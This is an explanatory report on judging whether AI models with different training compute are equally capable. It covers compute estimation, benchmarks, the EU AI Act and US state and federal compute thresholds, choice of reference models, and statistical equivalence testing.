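# How to judge whether two AI models are equally capable when their training compute differs

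## Training compute and capability

Meta released the large language model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 that December. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. Yet DeepSeek-V3 had the higher combined score on four tests in a trial run for the European Commission's research centre, reported in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025).

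A model's training compute is the total number of operations performed to train it, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. A chip's speed, by contrast, is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 processor running at its peak speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 200,000 times as many.

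Laws on advanced AI mostly pick out models by training compute. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶ (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the European threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of it. A regulator who suspects that DeepSeek-V3 is just as capable therefore needs evidence other than training compute.

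### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short formula gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the same research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues derive the six by counting operations. To predict the next token, the computer runs the model forwards, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then runs backwards through the model to work out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

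The inputs come from the developers' own reports, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The ratio of training compute is about 11.5. Nearly all of it comes from the difference in active parameters, since the two companies trained their models on almost the same amount of text.

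Erben and colleagues advise counting only active parameters in the formula, because inactive ones require no arithmetic, and this remains the convention. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all its parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for a given token. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly suggest that DeepSeek-V3 took more compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the same convention to estimate the training compute of Trinity Large at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters that are active.

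The formula is approximate and leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a passage to one another. That computation grows with the length of the passage. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two differ by about 7%.

A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they reached. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. At the H100's 16-bit peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips could have performed 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so a total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ means they ran at about a third of their peak. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range. DeepSeek did much of the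 work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is twice as high, and the share of that peak is 17%, slightly below the usual range. If the reported hours are right, DeepSeek could have used at most 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of Llama's total, even if every chip had run at its 8-bit peak throughout.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers use compute at several stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens and picks up most of its knowledge of language and the world. The developer then tunes the model in post-training, partly by training it to imitate examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly graded answers more likely. Inference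 is the use of the finished model to answer questions, and it does not change the parameters.

Pretraining took about 96% of DeepSeek-V3's training chip-hours and post-training about 0.2%. The rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts. A calculation based only on pretraining tokens therefore includes nearly all of the model's training compute, but it includes a smaller share for models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

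The six-operations rule can also undercount the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the computer has to generate attempts before the model can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and around 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

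Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or about 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3 and 810 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Training compute doesn't include these operations, but a model often does better when it generates several thousand tokens of reasoning before answering than when it answers immediately. Two models with equal training compute may therefore perform quite differently if one is given more inference compute for each question.

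### Benchmark scores and what they measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. MMLU-Pro, for example, has questions from many academic subjects with ten answer options each, so blind guessing earns about 10%. GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs.

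A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Meta's report compares the same two models on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, under two kinds of prompt. With five worked examples in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads Llama 3.1 405B by 89.9 to 87.3. With no examples and an instruction to reason step by step, Llama leads by 88.6 to 88.3. Published scores often come from different laboratories using different prompts, so small differences between them are weak evidence about which model is better.

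General capability means how well a model does across a wide range of tasks. Estimating it takes many tests, because one benchmark covers only one kind of task. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a proposal for applying the EU's AI Act, divides general capability into four cognitive domains, including quantitative and logical reasoning, and combines the results into one measure of generality. A specific dangerous capability is much narrower, such as the ability to give meaningful help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers and government institutes test for such capabilities separately, in dangerous-capability evaluations.

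A model's skill at one task can improve much more than its general capability. Erben and colleagues describe a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on well-chosen examples, which used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models of this kind still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects. Extra training could improve a dangerous skill in the same way. Two models found to be equally capable in general might therefore not be equally dangerous, and a model well below the frontier might still be hazardous in one field.

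### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute and capability rise together as long as training methods stay the same. As training compute grows, a model's error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Benchmark scores tend to improve too, though less smoothly. The Llama 3 family is a good example because Meta trained each model in much the same way on about 15 trillion tokens.

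| Model | Training compute | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 66.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 73.3% | 51.1% |

Within this family, the operation count ranks the models correctly. If anything, the table understates the effect of compute, because Meta used the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. The ranking doesn't hold outside the family. DeepSeek-V3 used about half the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter Llama but scored higher on MMLU-Pro, where DeepSeek reports 75.9%. The two models were released only five months apart, so which generation of methods a model belongs to depends more on its design than on its release date. Meta deliberately chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable.

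The other large advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens. Scores on capability tests exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until after release, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. This timing matters for any duty that should apply during development, such as protecting the model from theft. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments would rather regulate capabilities directly, but fall back on compute because they often learn of capabilities only when the system already exists.

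Training compute is also harder to dispute than a benchmark result, which can be challenged over prompts, tools and the choice of questions. The number of operations can be calculated from a few figures, and a regulator can check it against the chips a company owns or the records of the cloud provider it rented from. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, so a high compute threshold exempts small developers. They also say a threshold is difficult to evade, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same architecture and training algorithm will generally get a weaker model.

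These arguments support using compute for a first screening, but they have limits. Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. This hardly matters for ordinary training runs, since the parameter and hardware methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models, which is small beside a tenfold gap. It is harder to agree on what to include, such as the compute used for another model whose outputs served as training data. Heim and Koessler's point about evasion holds only for a given architecture and algorithm, and these differ between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter, followed by capability tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a less direct one.

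### Three things that loosen the link

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the training compute needed to reach a given capability. As it continues, models trained below a fixed compute threshold become increasingly capable.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. For example, DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to improve the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.

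Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and enough tokens to reason. When elicitation fails, the model's score can be nearly meaningless. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and it ranked third from last among 33 models.

### The steps of a comparison

Judging whether a smaller model is comparable to a frontier model takes six steps. Their order matters because an assessor who sets the standard after seeing the scores can pick one that produces the verdict they want.

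1. Read the rule. Establish what the law compares, and whether a model below the compute line can fall under it at all.
2. Fix the comparison. Name the reference model, against which the smaller model will be judged, and the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference in capability that still counts as comparable.
3. Elicit scores. Run both models on the same benchmarks, with equal care over prompts, tools and the compute allowed for each answer.
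4. Combine the scores. Turn results on many benchmarks into an estimate of general capability, with a statement of how uncertain it is.
5. Check the result against compute. A model that does far better than its declared compute would predict may have better methods or a strong teacher behind it, but its developer may also have undercounted the operations or trained it on the test questions.
6. Decide. Ask whether the difference lies within the margin once the uncertainty is taken into account, and whether the evidence is strong enough for the legal duty that would follow.

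## What the legal tests ask to be compared

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model's legal status depends partly on how its capabilities compare with those of other models. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois instead use only a fixed threshold of training compute to decide which models they cover. A capable model trained with little compute can therefore fall under the strictest European rules but outside the state laws. Lawmakers in California and New York considered wording that would have covered some of these models, but removed it.

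### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

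Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111* page includes this definition in the text of the recital. The definition doesn't mention compute, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP has high-impact capabilities if it performs as well as the best models, and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has to meet the same standard.

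Anyone applying the definition has to settle several things that it leaves open:

- **Which models.** The most advanced models are in the plural, with no number. Matching the very best model is a much harder test than matching the fifth best.
- **How close.** "Match" comes without a margin, so it is unclear whether a model two points behind on a hundred-point test qualifies.
- **Which capabilities.** The definition doesn't list any, or say whether a model must equal the leaders in all of them.
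- **What evidence.** "Recorded" suggests measured results from real models. That would exclude a hypothetical model, though it might include a laboratory's internal results for a model it hasn't released.
- **When.** There is no date. The frontier moves, and a model that matched it at release can be well behind a year later.

The legal tests require a comparison with the strongest models, a narrower group than all models above the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, but that would not settle its legal status, because Llama may not have been one of the strongest models. An assessor in December 2024 would have had to compare DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other leading models of that month.

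### The 10²⁵ presumption

Article 51(2) creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. It does not create a presumption that a model below this threshold lacks them.

Recital 111, part of the preamble that guides interpretation of the Act, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, which raises the question of how much of a teacher model's compute to include. It also says that any later thresholds and benchmarks should strongly predict a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

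The definition moves with the most advanced models, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed until it is amended. As developers spend more on training, the threshold covers models that are no longer close to the best. As methods improve, other models can reach a given level of capability with less compute than the threshold. Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons. The Commission could raise or lower the thresholds, and would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

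The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026. A package of amendments that took effect that day (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute as *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, among other changes, but left the compute presumption as it was. Article 51 specifies no benchmark, passing score or reference model. The method that Hobbhahn and colleagues drew up for the Commission's research centre would supply these, but it is a proposal and has no legal force.

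### Who has to prove what

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. A provider can easily tell when a model meets the test through training compute. The duty also covers a model below the compute threshold whose capabilities meet the definition, but without an official method for assessing them, its provider can't be sure when the two weeks begin.

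When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", including when the evidence is inconclusive, the Commission must reject them and the classification stands.

It is less clear what the provider has to show. The think tank Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes the rebuttal as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, whereas Article 52 refers to an absence of systemic risk. Article 3(65) connects the two by defining systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider that proves its model is less capable than the frontier has therefore removed the basis for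 the risk. But under the wording of Article 52, a provider could also concede that its model matches the frontier and argue that something else about the model makes it safe.

Below the line, the Commission has to act. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on the Act. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page sets out the criteria that the Commission must take into account:

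- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, training time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without extra training, how readily it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use
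- its reach in the internal market, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

The annex doesn't assign weights to its seven criteria, and only one of them measures capability directly. Because Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact, the Commission could in principle designate a widely used model with mediocre scores. Designation therefore doesn't establish that a model is as capable as frontier models. A model with few parameters, modest compute and excellent scores would rate high on some criteria and low on others.

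A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. If other companies release much stronger models, that might well be such a reason. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

If the Act had been fully in force when Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 were released, the two models would have started from different legal positions. Llama, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and Meta would have had to rebut that presumption. DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have faced no presumption. DeepSeek would have had to notify the Commission only if its model matched the most advanced ones, and if it didn't notify, the Commission would have had to show that the model matched them. The burden of proof would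 have differed in this way even if the two models had scored identically on every benchmark.

### A reference model that lightens duties

The EU also uses a comparison between models for the opposite purpose. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a provider can skip some of the work for a new model, including independent external evaluation, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

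The Code defines both sides of the comparison more exactly than Article 3(64) does. The reference must be a particular model that either was on the market before the Code was published or has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, as it does for its own earlier models but seldom for a competitor's.

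The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question. The provider must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk.

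This comparison covers one risk at a time. The Center for Data Innovation lists the Code's four main risks as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. A model could pass the comparison for one risk and fail it for another, so the result is weak evidence of general capability.

The provider's incentive is also reversed, because a company seeking the lighter treatment benefits if its new model scores low. Careless elicitation would help the company by lowering that score, so an assessor would have to check that the tests brought out the new model's abilities as thoroughly as the reference model's.

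### California's abandoned equivalence clause

California nearly wrote a comparison of general capability into law in 2024. Early drafts of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener on the safety of the largest models, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the spring, they also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained in 2024 with more than 10²⁶ operations. Performance was to be measured by benchmarks commonly used to assess the general performance of leading models.

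Unlike the European definition, this clause used a fixed reference, the capability achievable with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, regardless of later advances. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, matching that reference would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027. The clause would then cover more models every year, and the cost of training one would fall until small companies and universities could afford it.

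The reference was also hypothetical, since few or no models had been trained with 10²⁶ operations by the spring of 2024. The Center for Data Innovation names Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to pass that mark. A developer would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to estimate how a 10²⁶ model would score, and then predict whether its own planned model would do as well. The phrase "reasonably be expected" at least allowed a judgement before training. But the expectation had to come from the amount of compute, so it is doubtful that the clause would have covered a small model that performed well because it was distilled from a strong one.

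Amendments in June 2024 dropped the equivalence clause and added a cost test, under which a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. An analysis for the privacy committee of the California State Assembly responded to fears about the burden on startups by noting that the $100 million figure was part of the definition and that only future legislation could change it. The old clause could not give this protection, because it would have covered cheaper models as methods improved.

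A later version of the bill kept some flexibility. According to the legislative database LegiPlex, it would have created a Board of Frontier Models and required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation each year from January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

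### The state laws

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and compares only compute. The definition reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack covers any foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model) that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. The European text counts only floating-point operations, so California's wording is slightly wider in this respect.

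The law applies to developers who have started training a model and intend to use that much compute, so a developer can tell from its own plans whether it is covered. The strictest rules apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), the legislature raised that figure from $100 million in response to objections. It also removed from the bill foundation models below the compute threshold and the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

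SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, and to make recommendations to the legislature. The department must consider how early and how simply a developer can tell whether the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three considerations favour compute over a capability test. Any recommendation would take effect only if the legislature acted on it.

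New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California. It covered models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute cost, and also models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation clause depended on a model's origin, so it would not have covered an independently trained model with the same scores. The definition of distillation referred to a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities, but the act did not require anyone to test the student against its teacher.

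The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's language, and that Illinois adopted a matching definition in SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them now lets a regulator extend the law to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, even if that model equals the best in the world.

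### Bills before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties also depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, which must undergo outside assessment, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

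Under the bill, a model's capability matters only once the model has used enough training compute to be covered. A large developer must then identify risk thresholds and assess whether each of its frontier models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

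A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the threshold at least every two years and, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account, set it at the level best calculated to include models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. But the official could only *increase* it. If better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, meeting that aim would require a lower threshold, which the official would have no power to set.

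A power to raise the threshold but not lower it makes sense if the main worry is that the law will cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also warns about risky models that escape the definition, and recommends that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, develop and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

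Other federal proposals use the same number. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte published before the FRONTIER Act, has a matching definition. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets the threshold for an "advanced artificial intelligence system" at more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The bill would therefore allow a switch to a capability test, though the process would be slow.

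Three newer proposals would give the government stronger powers over the models they cover. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a mistake about which models count as advanced would have worse consequences than under a reporting law.

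The SAFE AI Act would create a different need for comparison. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the Act would set safety requirements for frontier AI, but does not define which models count as frontier. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let CAISI require companies to keep within bounds on "the rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce such a bound, CAISI would have to compare a company's new model with its earlier ones and measure the gain. This would require a scale on which a five-point gain means the same at the top as in the middle, which a ranking does not provide.

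Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill among lawmakers, and *Politico* published it in October 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already is. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that other AI safety advocates also objected and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

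### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Reference | A small but capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(a) | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models; presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Moving for capability; fixed for compute until the Commission amends it | Covered if it matches the leaders, but with no presumption |
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) | Commission decision that capabilities or impact are equivalent | Moving; seven criteria without weights | The Commission can designate it |
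| EU Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" | Scores no higher than a safe reference model's, for one risk | A particular model, chosen by the provider | Lighter duties if it is already classified as having systemic risk |
| California SB 1047, spring 2024 drafts (dropped) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or enough compute to expect similar performance | Fixed at what 10²⁶ operations could achieve in 2024 | Covered if its compute made such performance likely |
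| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Fixed; yearly review, changed only by the legislature | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, before March 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distillation from such a model | Fixed | Covered only if distilled from a frontier model at sufficient cost |
| New York RAISE Act as amended; Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Fixed | Not covered |
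| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Fixed; the regulator can only raise it | Not covered |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | Fixed; a new definition needs a joint resolution | Not covered unless Congress approves a new definition |

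## Choosing the reference model, the margin and the burden of proof

Suppose a small model scores 66% and a frontier model 70% on the same 198-question test, the size of GPQA-diamond. Whether the small model counts as comparable depends on which model is the reference, how large a gap still counts as a match, and which verdict applies by default if the evidence is unclear. With scores this close, changing any of these choices can reverse the verdict.

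### Fixed and moving references

The simplest reference is a named model, such as Llama 3.1 405B. This gives developers a clear standard to test their own models against before release. But, as with California's abandoned clause, the standard gets easier to meet as methods improve, so it eventually covers smaller firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that these firms may be unable to comply. A company can also withdraw a closed model, which leaves later assessors with only its old scores.

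Another option is the best model at the time of the test. The EU AI Act and the safety commitments adopted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul both refer to the most advanced models in this way. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes the frontier under such definitions as "a moving capability boundary". Choosing the reference by its score can overstate its ability, because the top scorer is often partly lucky. If five equally capable models each take a 198-question test, the winner's score will typically be two or three points too high. An assessor can avoid this by choosing the reference from earlier results and then testing it again.

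A reference can also lag behind the frontier by a fixed time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, sets out its membership criteria on its *Our mission* page, where it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months", on either conventional benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made this definition wider than the current state of the art to include more of the organisations that could contribute to its work.

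Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a similar definition in their proposal for outside audits of AI companies. It covers any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. In their view, the main difference from the Forum's definition is that theirs includes systems, such as a model combined with tools. Other differences in wording could also change which models qualify. A model can meet the Forum's definition through a dangerous capability alone, whereas Brundage and colleagues consider only general capability. The Forum compares a model only with widely deployed ones, while "state of the art" could include a model that its developer hasn't released. And if progress stopped for over a year, two models tied for first place would both still meet Brundage and colleagues' definition, but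 neither would meet the Forum's, because neither would outperform the other.

If the reference model changes over time, the duties attached to a model can lapse even though that model has not changed. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by 10 points every six months, and in July 2025 a developer releases a model that scores 66.

| Date | Best score | Best score a year earlier | Within 5 points of the current best? | Better than the best of a year earlier? | Within 5 points of a fixed reference scoring 70? |
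|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 70 | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| January 2026 | 80 | 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | 90 | 70 | No | No | Yes |

Whether it makes sense to release a model from its duties depends on why those duties exist. Brundage and colleagues focus on the frontier partly because people understand the newest capabilities least. On that reasoning, a model needs less scrutiny once researchers have had a year to study it. But if the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, a stronger model from another company doesn't reduce that risk. A law could use a moving reference to decide when the duties start to apply to a model, and still require separate evidence of safety before lifting them.

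The allowed gap also depends on how fast the frontier advances. In the table, a one-year lag allows a gap of 20 points. If the frontier advanced by only 4 points a year, the same lag would allow a gap of 4, which is too small to measure reliably with 198 questions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope.

A US export rule of January 2025, which the government later withdrew, compared a model's training compute with a reference that could change over time. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the rule did not control models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). One company's release could therefore free another company's model from export controls.

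### Setting the margin

The equivalence margin can't be derived from statistics. It depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026). Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), companies should fix the margin before the trial. When they claim that two treatments are similarly effective, they should justify the margin by what matters to patients. If no trial of feasible size can rule out an important difference, they should say so rather than choose a wider margin that they can meet.

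AI has no agreed equivalent of a patient's outcome on which to base the margin, but known differences between models give some guidance. The 405-billion-parameter Llama took about six times as much compute to train as the 70-billion one, and scores 6.9 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 4.4 points higher on GPQA. With a 5-point margin, the two models would be comparable on GPQA but not on MMLU-Pro, before allowing for sampling error. A 5-point difference also matters more near the top of the scale, where a fall from 98% to 93% more than triples the number of mistakes. A margin on a combined scale, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, avoids some of these problems, although scores on it have uncertainty intervals too.

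An assessor can check how much the verdict depends on the margin by repeating the comparison with different margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight models using a margin of 5 points, then repeated the tests at 3 and 7. Many published claims have no margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (a copy stored with less precise numbers) was as good as the original, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

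### Difference, non-inferiority and equivalence

The 198 questions are only a sample of those that could test the same skill, so the measured gap of 4 points is partly luck. The standard error estimates how far such a measurement typically falls from the true gap. For two models that answer separate sets of n questions and get shares p₁ and p₂ right, it is

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

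In the example this gives 4.7 points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured gap, so it runs from 11.7 points worse to 3.7 points better. With a 5-point margin, an assessor could apply any of these tests:

| Test | What it can establish | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The models are not equally good | The interval excludes zero |
| Non-inferiority | The small model is at most 5 points worse | The whole interval is above −5 |
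| Equivalence | The gap is under 5 points in either direction | The whole interval is between −5 and +5 |

The equivalence test combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the small model is more than 5 points worse and the other to rule out that it is more than 5 points better. Each has a 5% risk of error, so the matching interval is 90%. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a standard introduction, recommends setting the bounds beforehand. The European Medicines Agency's draft uses stricter 95% intervals, which reduce the risk to 2.5% for each test.

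A non-inferiority test suits a legal standard of matching or exceeding the frontier better than an equivalence test does. A model 20 points ahead of the reference would fail an equivalence test, though it clearly meets the legal standard.

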